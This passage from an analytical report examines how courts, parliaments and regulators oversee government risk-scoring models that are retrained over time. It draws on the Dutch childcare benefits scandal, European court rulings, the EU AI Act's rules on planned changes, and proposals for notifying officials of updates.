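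Parliament was still receiving incorrect information in December 2021, when Van Huffelen's second letter stated that the investigations of childcare providers had not used the model. Journalists' questions led the office to look again, and in April 2022 the government had to tell the House that a team involved in starting such investigations had received the risk scores. For four months, members had relied on a false account of where the scores went. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with other bodies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

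Useful information also reached the public before the minister sent it to parliament. The profile of the 1,000 highest scores went to an advisory committee in late 2019, and the government released it under freedom of information law around the end of 2020. The minister sent it to the House in November 2021, after Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked her to publish the model. The minister replied that software could not be turned into readable documents at the push of a button. She sent instructions, data descriptions and a privacy assessment that the office had completed in March 2021, eight months after formally ending the model.

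Members then asked which risk factors the model had used, how heavily each had counted, and when. The office could list the inputs but could not measure the effect of each one over time, because the weights could change from month to month and the inputs affected one another. For example, two people registered at an address might be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the model used that number together with the number of children. Removing one input would also have changed the weights of the others. This is update opacity across a whole programme, and poor records made it worse. Toeslagen had not documented any training before March 2016 and could not retrieve the input values for 2014.

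The tax office's internal evaluations covered technical performance, case handling and the money recovered. Van Huffelen conceded that the office had reflected too little on the model's purpose and overall results. The 1,000-score profile shows that simply comparing groups could reveal the main pattern without explaining any individual weight. A committee that had requested such a comparison every year could probably have detected the problem much earlier, however often the weights changed.

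### What the courts could see

Applicants appealed to a court in only 334 of the 92,882 selections between 2014 and 2019. In childcare cases, an objection to the office took 118 days on average, and an appeal to a court took another 292. A parent who went through both would have waited about 13 months, long enough for the office to retrain the model two or three times. Which version had selected her mattered little to her appeal, because the judge decided whether she was entitled to the benefit. Neither she nor the reviewer knew why the model had picked her file.

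The courts had long accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law on entitlement. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefits, abandoned it in October 2019. Two years later, in a review of the court's own case law, its judges acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long. The district courts conceded in a separate review that they had largely followed the higher court when they could have done more to protect parents. These admissions concern the law on repayment, where the judges had full power to change their interpretation. They had much less chance to discover that families were being selected unequally, because each file showed only one family.

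Civil-society groups challenged the law that authorised SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data from several public bodies to flag possible fraud. Because they challenged the law itself, the case didn't depend on a claimant discovering that software had flagged her. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life. *Governing algorithmic decision-making in government*, a Rathenau Instituut memorandum for the Dutch Senate, summarises the reason as a failure to balance the social interest properly against the infringement of citizens' rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, and the lack of transparency counted against the law, so the judges could rule without knowing which version of the software was in use.

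### Inquiries, audits and the register

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials about childcare benefits in 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, six months after Toeslagen had formally stopped using the model and ten months before the House received the model's documents. Its members therefore judged the policy before they could examine the software.

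A second, broader inquiry examined why this had happened. In February 2024 the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening's *Blind voor mens en recht* concluded that all three branches of the state, including parliament, had been blind to people and the law. It criticised the model for relying on inputs without statistical relevance and for not correcting bias. The Dutch cabinet gave its substantive reply more than nine months later, on 5 December, in *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024).

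The Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and performance, offers more regular scrutiny. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms that covers governance, data and the model, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It applied the framework to nine government algorithms in 2022, and only three met all the basic requirements. In 2024 it asked 70 central-government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, about 5% of which were in the national algorithm register. Audits like these are police patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, but nine algorithms are a small sample, and each may change after its audit.

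The register opened in December 2022. The year before, Amnesty International had called for one, along with a ban on self-learning algorithms in decisions that affect people's rights. That ban would be stricter than the limits French and European courts have set. Register entries state whether a system is self-learning, which warns readers that it may change, but the label is ambiguous. In November 2021 van Huffelen told the House that Toeslagen was not using any self-learning models. Five months later, the office's analysis mentioned a model for predicting problematic repayments that was due to be retrained at the end of 2022. Both statements can be true if "self-learning" excludes models that staff retrain.

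An accurate "yes" for the old childcare model would still have left out most of what overseers needed, including that the threshold depended on staffing, that other teams used the scores, and that nationality had been dropped in October 2018. A more useful entry would give the date and reason for each change, and the share of each group selected before and after it. Readers could then look for material changes without deciding whether the software or its operators had made them.

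### Who translates the law into code

Juliette Ermers works for the Senate's digitalisation committee and is doing doctoral research at Utrecht University on how parliament can strengthen its oversight of algorithms that carry out the law. In myScience's *Parliament must gain control over the use of algorithms*, she describes power moving away from parliament in stages. As the welfare state grew, parliament left more rules to the executive. When agencies automated their work, programmers, often with little legal training, began turning those rules into code, so the code could depart from what legislators intended. A self-learning system may go further and develop decision rules that no longer follow directly from any law.

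The Rathenau Instituut's memorandum supports the middle step with an example. Dutch law on how much income creditors must leave a debtor sets out exact amounts and calculations, which programmers can copy almost directly. But if a law allows an agency to withdraw a licence for serious defects, someone has to decide which defects count as serious, and in an automated system that person may be a programmer. Parliament debates such value judgements when it writes them into a bill, but it doesn't supervise the programmer. The memorandum suggests involving IT specialists in drafting laws and requiring impact assessments or audits that record these choices.

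The childcare case fits this argument only in part. Toeslagen had built the legal conditions for benefits into its main payment system, but the risk model was used to select whom to check, and the law on entitlement gave little guidance on that. Comparing the code with the statute line by line could have shown that the payment system was lawful and still missed the unequal selection. It might not have prevented the ruinous debts either, because these came from a strict reading of the law that officials and judges shared. To control such a model, parliament would need to ask which past cases count as "incorrect", which inputs staff may use, and what may happen to someone with a high score.

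Ermers also blames parliament for not using the right tools to detect the problems. She notes that senators work part-time and that some know little about digital systems. When she gave the interview, she was still doing case studies at two agencies to find out which powers and information would help. Her research had not yet shown that more technical knowledge improves oversight, and the wrong answers of 2017 and 2021 suggest that expertise is of limited use if officials don't supply accurate information.

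Toeslagen first responded by returning to simpler rules. In September 2021 it approved a trial of a model on 500 rent-benefit applications. The model had no learned weights and used fixed inputs, such as whether the rent had changed three times in quick succession. Reviewers knew why the model had selected a case and told the applicant the reason. Amsterdam, by contrast, later tried to build a fairer learning model for welfare fraud.

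National standards were slower to arrive. The coalition that took office in 2024 promised a scientific standard for government models and algorithms. Under this standard, they would have to be public and traceable and come with a leaflet explaining what they can and cannot be used for. In January 2025, Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra (2025) asked the government in *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra* to explain its plans for the standard before April. Pieter Omtzigt had pursued the benefits scandal for years as a member of the House, and the motion came four years after the scandal brought down a government.

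## French and European rulings on algorithms that revise their own rules

In June 2018, while Toeslagen was still running its childcare model, France's Constitutional Council, which checks bills against the constitution, considered whether an agency may let a model change its own criteria. Dutch courts did not have to decide that question when they ruled on the repayment of benefits and on the SyRI law. The EU's Court of Justice considered it in 2022, in a case about airline passengers. The French and EU rulings both depend largely on whether a person reviews a change before the agency relies on it.

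### What France's Constitutional Council decided

A French bill of 2018 on personal data let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike it down before it took effect. Paragraph 66 of the Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) sets out their argument, which focused on self-learning algorithms that can revise the rules they apply. If such an algorithm refuses someone a grant under a rule it formed overnight, the agency can't know the rule behind its own decision. The senators argued that agencies would be surrendering the power to make regulations, which the constitution gives to the prime minister. They added that the state must publish its regulations, which it can't do if nobody can determine the rules in advance.

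The Council upheld this part of the bill but read limits into it. It replied in paragraph 69 that the bill lets an algorithm assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria the controller defined in advance. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data, here usually the agency. Since the algorithm could apply only existing law, the Council saw no surrender of regulatory power. It didn't discuss publication separately, but on this reasoning there would be no new rules to publish. The answer works well for an algorithm that calculates a grant from a fixed scale, but less well for a learned model, because the agency chooses the inputs and goal while the software works out how much each input counts.

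Paragraph 70 adds three conditions. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and explain its main features on request. The person must be able to appeal to officials, who may not rely on the algorithm alone when they reconsider the decision, and a judge who hears a later challenge may demand details of the algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or political opinions. Because of the duty to explain, the Council ruled that an agency can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

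In paragraph 71, the Council held that the controller must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the controller can explain to each person, in detail and in plain terms, how the algorithm handled their case. An agency therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

These rulings still allow an agency to use a self-revising algorithm to advise an official, or to let one decide alone if the agency controls and validates the revisions. The Dutch childcare model would have been allowed on both grounds, since reviewers made the final decision and staff retrained the model.

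The Council also left open what counts as a rule. From early August, Greece's Eva kept the same formula for updating its estimates, but it revised the estimates, which determined whom to test, every night. Eva therefore revised its own rules only if "rules" means the estimates rather than the formula. That meaning fits the Council's reasoning better, because an agency that knows only the formula can't explain why it picked a particular person on a particular day.

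Later rulings have made it harder to avoid restrictions by relying on the "sole basis" condition. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A government agency whose officials almost always follow a score may face the same argument. In May 2023 the French Council reviewed a law for the Paris Olympics that allowed a trial of software to spot events such as crowd surges in surveillance video. Although the software only alerted people, the Council stressed that the law kept the software's development, use and any changes under human control.

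### The air passenger case

Airlines must send booking data on passengers entering or leaving the EU to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". These criteria might pick out someone who bought a ticket at the last minute, in cash, for a route that drug traffickers often use. An official reviews each match before the unit passes it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on the system, and the Constitutional Court referred questions to the EU court.

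In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU directive behind the system but interpreted it restrictively. According to paragraph 194, the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. By naming the weights, the court avoided the ambiguity in the French decision. The prohibition also covers a model whose learning formula is fixed but whose weights change without human intervention or review.

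Paragraph 195 gives the reason. If nobody can say why a program matched a passenger, the official has nothing to review and the passenger can't show that the match was discriminatory. She may then lose her right to an effective remedy in court.

The judges also set requirements that apply even if the criteria never learn. The criteria may not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage, even indirectly, and must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. The units have to review and update them regularly to reduce false positives, document all processing and give their reviewers objective standards for checking a match. A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities don't necessarily have to show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, the court must be able to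 examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and she must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk.

The French limit does not apply when an official makes the final decision. In the passenger system, an official already reviews every match, but the EU judges still required people to control changes to the criteria.

### A ban on machine learning, or only on unreviewed change?

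Paragraph 194 can be read in two ways. It excludes "self-learning systems ('machine learning'), capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the way the assessment works. On the broad reading, the words after the comma describe machine learning in general, so a unit can't use any model that learned its criteria from data. Paragraph 195 gives this reading some support, because a complex model can be just as hard to explain after its developers freeze it.

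Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the judgment narrowly, as excluding only systems that change their criteria without any human intervention or review and systems too opaque for a passenger to challenge. Developers can combine learning with human decisions at many points, and future software might give satisfactory reasons for its matches. He therefore warns that security agencies could avoid the limit by choosing systems it doesn't cover. Thönnes had worked for a civil liberties group on a similar case against the directive.

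The narrow reading fits the text better, because judges who wanted to exclude all machine learning would have had no reason to mention human review. The court also told the units to keep updating their criteria from experience. An analyst could presumably use machine learning to find patterns in old cases, check them, and write some into fixed criteria. But human approval alone wouldn't make an unexplainable model acceptable, because the objection in paragraph 195 would remain. The ruling also interprets one word in one directive, so paragraph 194 doesn't directly bind a benefits office, although the court's reasoning about effective remedies could apply to other systems under EU law.

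### Does human review prevent discrimination?

Janneke Gerards argues in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) that human review doesn't itself prevent discrimination. The judges let units base criteria on passengers' conduct and on what officials have learned from experience. But officials can stereotype too, so this may replace one risk of discrimination with another. She adds that it isn't obvious that people would make fewer mistakes or give clearer reasons.

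The Dutch case supports her. Toeslagen's staff relied partly on this kind of experience when they made citizenship an input, and only retraining on newer cases corrected their assumption.

Reviewing matches is also difficult when the thing reviewers are looking for is rare. Suppose that 10 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and that the criteria match 9 of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The reviewers receive about 1,009 matches, of which about 1,000 are false positives. Someone who has to clear 99% of the matches may rely on quick impressions.

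Gerards thinks the procedural duties offer better protection, especially documentation, objective review standards and access for courts and regulators. She wishes the judges had also required safeguards against discrimination in the programming and training, and ways to detect discriminatory results. Such checks would compare results across many passengers, which an official reviewing a single match cannot do.

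### Three systems under the two rulings

Under the French decision, a benefits office may not let a model that updates every night refuse applications by itself unless the office controls and validates the updates. This limit doesn't apply if the model only recommends a refusal and an official genuinely decides. A passenger unit couldn't use such a model even to select people for an official to review, because its criteria would change without human review. Approving every night's version would be impractical, and neither court has said whether it is enough to approve a range within which the model may change.

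If staff instead retrain the model every quarter and a named official signs off each version, this satisfies the French limit on self-revision as long as the sign-off is real. The office must still be able to explain individual decisions. In a passenger unit, this arrangement would fail on the broad reading. It would pass on the narrow reading unless the model were too complex for anyone to explain why it matched a passenger.

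If a supplier replaces its model without telling the agency, neither limit on self-revision applies when read literally, because the supplier's staff made the change rather than the algorithm. The agency would still have trouble meeting other requirements. In France it must keep control of the algorithm's changes, which it can't do if it doesn't know about them. EU law requires passenger units themselves to set and review the criteria and to document the processing. An agency could therefore break the law if its contract doesn't require the supplier to announce changes.

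### What validation would have to include

Neither court defined validation, but the duties they imposed suggest what it would require. The agency would have to give each version a date and an identifier and keep a working copy, since a person may ask for an explanation, or a judge for evidence, long after a newer version has replaced it. Before approving an update, staff could run past cases through the old and new versions and list everyone whose result changes.

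Comparing only the totals for two versions can hide a change in who is flagged. Suppose the old version flags 1,000 of 100,000 claimants, including 500 single parents, and the new one also flags 1,000, but 700 are single parents. An official who sees only the total won't know that 200 more single parents now face an investigation. The comparison should therefore cover each affected group and include false positives where the agency knows them.

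Staff should also try to explain a sample of individual results, especially those that differ between versions. If they can't, they have found update opacity before anyone has lost a benefit because of it. The official who signs off on an update needs the time and authority to refuse it, and should record the reasons for accepting it so that a judge or auditor could see whether the review had any effect. An official who has approved every version within minutes has probably not validated them in the sense the French Council meant.

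### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2023) reviewed police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let software search large police databases for connections. Hesse used a system from the American company Palantir. According to bidt, a digital research institute, this system was only an algorithm, but the law was broad enough to allow AI as well. The judges therefore set standards for AI even though the police were not yet using it.

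The judges warned that a self-learning system can move so far from its original programming that the state can no longer oversee it. Police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. If parliament lets police analyse data as a precaution, before there is any identifiable danger, the statute must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. It isn't enough for the police to configure their software cautiously, since they could change the settings later.

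The judges accepted that technical rules need frequent updating and that parliament can't write them all. Parliament may leave details to the administration but must require it to document and publish the criteria it uses. This partly answers the French senators' point about publicity, since the statute sets the permitted methods and the published criteria show how the police apply them. The court added that, for complex software, legislation may have to require the state to monitor the software's performance over time, but it didn't specify how.

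### Explanations and source code

In February 2025 the EU court decided a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

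Public bodies are generally subject to the same data protection right, although the police have separate rules. With an adaptive system, the explanation applies only to the version that made the decision. A claimant might learn that she would have qualified with an income €500 lower, reapply after her income falls, and be assessed by a retrained model with a different income threshold. The ruling doesn't entitle her to a comparison of the two versions.

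Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) considered whether the public could see the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. BOSCO returns a yes or a no without reasons. The transparency foundation Civio argued that it wrongly rejected widows and asked large families for consent that the law didn't require. The government said that publishing the code would infringe its intellectual property and help attackers reach sensitive data, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. It derived a principle of "algorithmic transparency" from the constitutional right to public information, and reasoned that an agency can usually foresee security risks and design its software to reduce them.

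BOSCO applies fixed legal conditions, so reading its code can reveal mistakes in how the law was translated into software. The code of a learned model is less informative because the model's weights come from the training data. Publishing the code of the Dutch childcare model could have shown how the model learned, but not how many points it gave for nationality in a particular month.

*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) builds on the Spanish ruling to argue that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, since both determine decisions in advance. Applied strictly to an adaptive model, that would mean publishing every new set of weights before using it. An agency could automate this for a model that updates nightly, but few readers could make sense of 365 sets a year without a summary of which outcomes had changed. The French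 Council accepted a less demanding standard in April 2020, in a students' union's case about university admissions. After the admission round, each university has to publish the criteria it used and the extent to which it used algorithms.

### Where judicial review helps and where it falls short

Courts have been most effective when they ruled on the law that authorises a system rather than on one version of its software. The table shows how long four of the challenges took and how many versions a model retrained every quarter would have gone through in that time.

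| Case | What the court examined | Time to ruling | Quarterly versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data bill | A bill not yet in force | 27 days | Less than 1 |
| Hamburg police law | A power the police had not yet used | 27 months | 9 |
| Air passengers | An EU directive and a Belgian law | 59 months | About 20 |
| BOSCO | A refusal to release source code | About 7 years from the first request | About 28 |

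The delay did no harm in Hamburg, because the judges voided the provision before the police had used the technology, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*. They gave Hesse, which was already using its system, until 30 September 2023 to rewrite its law. The delay mattered more in Spain, where Civio first asked for the code in 2018 and anyone wrongly refused a discount in the meantime had to argue their case without it (Civio, 2025).

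These challengers also didn't have to prove standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the case. The French constitution lets groups of senators refer a bill, Belgian law lets associations attack a statute directly, and anybody in Spain can request public information without giving a reason. An ordinary claimant has to know that something happened to her. The German judges observed that people usually don't know the police have analysed their data, so the administrative courts rarely get to review it. Very few of the Dutch model's selections reached a court either.

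Judges can reduce the obstacle of secrecy if they are willing to, though their answers differ in strength. France forbids an agency to let an algorithm decide alone if its workings must stay secret, which gives the agency a reason to choose a system it can explain. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling lets a court or regulator see the information and decide what to pass on to the claimant. That protects trade secrets better, but the claimant must rely on someone else to spot a flaw. The judge may need expert help to find one, or may defer to an outside audit, as some American proposals suggest.

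Remedies in individual cases are harder to improve. The Spanish government's lawyers argued that a rejected applicant needn't show that BOSCO had malfunctioned, because she could prove instead that she met the legal conditions. That might get her the discount, but the program could go on rejecting other eligible people. If the program uses a learning model, retraining may undo even a correction to the software. A court can order the agency to change its practice, but it normally returns to the matter only if someone sues again. Civio won access to BOSCO's code, but if a ministry rewrites a program after releasing its code, outsiders won't have seen the new version.

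## The EU AI Act and changes approved in advance

French and EU judges required people to control the changes that a system makes to its own criteria, but they left open whether someone can approve a range of changes at once. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows this for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, along with many used in policing, education and border control. If, before release, the organisation that develops a system (its "provider") describes the changes it expects, later updates that fit the description need no new assessment.

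### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

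Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider might state how often it will retrain the model, on what kind of data, and how far the error rates may move. A planned retraining that alters who gets a benefit can therefore be a material change without being a substantial modification.

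The provider chooses how widely to draw these limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a European think tank on regulation, calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means fewer reassessments later. No outside body has to check the limits for a benefits model beforehand. Among the systems that the Act classifies by their use, only biometric ones such as facial recognition may need an outside assessor. Providers of the other systems do their own assessments, and national regulators called market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards.

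All of this applies only to high-risk systems. A supplier might argue that its model only prepares an official's assessment, and such systems can be exempt. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the Dutch childcare model did. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that the Act also leaves a gap, because a system outside its high-risk list escapes the high-risk duties even if an agency uses it in a way that seriously affects people's rights.

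### What the supplier and the public body each owe

When a benefits office buys a model, the supplier is normally the provider and the office is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The Act divides the duties between them.

| Matter | Supplier | Public body |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Checks conformity before release and after any substantial modification | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
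| Logging | Makes the system record events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data under a written plan | Watches the system in use, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use if necessary |
| Data | Trains and tests the model on suitable data | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
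| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people with the authority to intervene |
| Feedback loops | Designs a learning system to reduce them and deals with any that remain | Has no separate duty |

The logs are supposed to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but an agency that keeps them only for the six-month minimum might delete them before a court rules. A Dutch parent who objected to a benefit decision and then appealed waited about 13 months for a judgment.

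Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, but random checks like those the Dutch office sometimes made would help.

Finding such bias may require sensitive data. Since July 2026 a new Article 4a has let agencies process data such as ethnic origin if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, restrict access, and delete the data afterwards. Article 4a allows an agency using a supplier's system to do this but doesn't require it to look for bias.

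The public body must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that many EU countries have no tradition of assessing administrative action this way in advance. The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority and enters a summary in an EU database, which is public except for areas such as policing and migration.

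The office must also update this assessment when it considers that one of those elements has changed. A planned retraining could therefore leave the supplier's assessment valid but require the office to revise its own, for instance because the new version affects a different group. The office needs to know about the retraining to recognise this. The supplier's instructions must describe the changes it has planned, so the office can learn what may change but not necessarily when. CERRE finds that the Act has few rules on how suppliers and users should notify each other of modifications, so their contract has to set them.

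### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including benefits models. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

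The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The postponed provisions include logging, the rule on feedback loops and the fundamental rights assessment. The articles on conformity assessment and monitoring after release are in other parts of the Act and formally apply already, but they have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

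The Act's bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, do apply in December 2026. So does a duty to help staff understand AI, although the July regulation weakened it so that employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Market surveillance authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. Data protection law, including the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*, applies to a benefits model regardless of these dates.

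Public bodies that already use a high-risk system when the rules start will have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly first. The July regulation doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change. If retraining doesn't count, an office that introduces a model in November 2027 and retrains it every quarter could retrain it about 11 times before the duties apply. The later deadline also gives agencies a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even to make it fairer.

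### A benefits model retrained every quarter

Suppose a benefits office starts using a supplier's new model in 2028 to flag housing benefit applications that probably don't meet the legal conditions. An official decides each flagged case. The supplier's assessment allows retraining every quarter on the latest 12 months of applications, with the same inputs. The false positive rate, the share of eligible applicants the model flags, must not exceed 8% in any group. At launch it is 4% for single parents and 5% for couples.

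**Routine retraining.** In the next version, the rate of wrong flags rises from 4% to 6% for single parents and stays at 5% for couples. The supplier planned the retraining and the result is within the limits, so the version needs no new assessment. Yet among 10,000 eligible single parents, it wrongly flags 600 instead of 400. If the rate for single parents had reached 9%, the supplier would have had to correct or discard the version. Releasing it uncorrected would have gone beyond the planned changes and would probably have been a substantial modification.

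**A new data source.** The supplier adds data on applicants' electricity use to help check whether they live at the address they gave. The first assessment didn't cover this, so a new assessment is necessary if the change affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate for some groups. That seems likely, since people who work away from home or can't afford heating may use little electricity. The supplier has to test the new version to find out. CERRE notes that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

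The police ask for the scores to help decide whom to investigate for organised fraud. This new purpose needs a new assessment even if the model stays the same, because the first one covered only decisions on housing benefit. If the police adapt the system for this purpose themselves, they become its provider and must do the assessment. The original supplier then has to give them technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing.

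Some changes are harder to classify. Using the model for childcare benefit as well would extend its purpose within one of the Act's listed uses, and CERRE considers it unclear when such an extension is large enough to count. CERRE also gives the example of an employer that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants through a menu the vendor provides. A benefits office that lowers its threshold in the same way will flag more people and may exceed the 8% limit, even if nobody retrains the model. The supplier can prevent confusion by stating which thresholds its assessment covers.

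Small changes can also add up. If the rate for single parents starts at 4% and rises by half a percentage point each quarter, it will double in two years without exceeding the limit. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but it warns about the cost and wants routine updates to remain exempt. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Under the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 96* (2026), the Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle some of these cases.

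### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers of medical software plan changes in advance. In its early framework, as *Update Opacity* explains, a "predetermined change control plan" specified which changes the manufacturer expected and which methods and controls would keep the software safe and effective. Congress gave these plans a basis in statute in 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

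- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. So a public regulator examines the limits on changes before the first version goes on sale, whereas the supplier of a European benefits model sets those limits and checks them itself.

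An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with such a plan. The software guides people without specialist training as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Cardiologists can judge whether images made with the old and new versions are good enough for a diagnosis, so the manufacturer can specify in advance what an acceptable update must achieve.

A benefits office has no equally good test. Its record of who was ineligible comes from its own officials, and in the Dutch case that record included parents who had only failed to answer a letter. Even with perfect records, people could disagree about which version is better. Suppose there are 10,000 eligible single parents and 40,000 eligible couples. One version wrongly flags 6% of each group, or 3,000 cases. Another wrongly flags 8% of the single parents and 3% of the couples, or 2,000 cases. The second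 makes 1,000 fewer mistakes but wrongly flags 200 more single parents, and more testing cannot show whether that is fair.

Medicine involves such choices too. Software that selects stroke patients for transfer to a specialist hospital has to balance missed cases against unnecessary transfers. But doctors largely agree on what a missed stroke is, and later scans can usually confirm one.

A plan for one system may also leave out its effects on others. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one supplier recalibrates its surgical risk score under an approved plan. A second supplier's ward alarm uses that score to set how closely it monitors each patient, so the alarm may start missing problems even though nobody has changed it. Something similar could happen in a benefits office that passes its scores to other teams, as the Dutch office did.

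### Telling officials about permitted changes

An update can stay within its approved limits and still change what officials should conclude from a score. *Update Opacity*, by Andrea Ferrario of the University of Zurich and Joshua Hatherley of the University of Copenhagen, focuses on this problem. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and after an update that experience may mislead them. The information they need may not exist, may be unavailable to them, or may be too technical to use in the time they have. Notices of every update would overwhelm them, but without any notice they would keep relying on habits formed with an older version.

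Their main example is a hypothetical system that advises doctors whether to treat stroke patients on site, transfer them or keep observing them. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the supplier retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and no new assessment is due, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps observing a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The supplier can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

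Ferrario and Hatherley propose two kinds of threshold. The first divides a system's measured performance into a few levels, and a fall to a lower level leads to correction or reassessment. They use levels so that small fluctuations don't constantly trigger a review. In their simplest example, the top level starts at 90% accuracy, so a fall from 95% to 91% has no formal consequence but a fall to 89% does.

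The second threshold deals with changes inside a level. The supplier tells users about an update if

Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of measurements at launch, mₜ is the same list after the update, Δ measures how far apart they are, and ε is the largest difference allowed without notifying officials. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. In the housing benefit example, the false positive rates for single parents and couples went from 4% and 5% to 6% and 5%, so Δ is 2 + 0 = 2 percentage points. If ε is 1.5 points, officials receive a notice even though the model is still below its 8% limit.

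Comparing each version with the launch version also catches gradual change. If the rate for single parents rises by half a point each quarter and nothing else moves, the fourth retraining triggers a notice. But every later version then triggers one too, even if it changes nothing further. An office could avoid this by starting a new comparison once officials have acknowledged a notice.

The formula can miss changes that the chosen measurements don't capture. For example, Δ is zero if two versions have the same error rates in every group but flag different people. An office could also measure the share of past cases whose result changes. *Update Opacity* lets the measurements and thresholds vary by setting and calls for documented reasons for the choice. The proposal is theoretical, and its experiment with real users has not yet been done.

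The notices would differ by reader. A doctor would see a line on the screen with the date of the update and the patients affected, and could open a short comparison. Managers would get a summary, and auditors a full record with test results. Recipients would acknowledge the notice so that an investigator could later establish who knew what. A useful notice in a benefits office might warn officials that more of the single parents the model flags are now likely to be eligible. The warning might not change their decisions, and there is evidence on this from a child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

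Dutch reviewers never saw the risk scores, so notifying them would have achieved little. Parliament, the data protection authority and the managers who chose the cases needed to know. Ferrario and Hatherley's scheme has no separate notice for parliament, but a committee could ask for the managers' summary, and the same threshold would mean it didn't receive a report on every retraining.

### Who sets the limits

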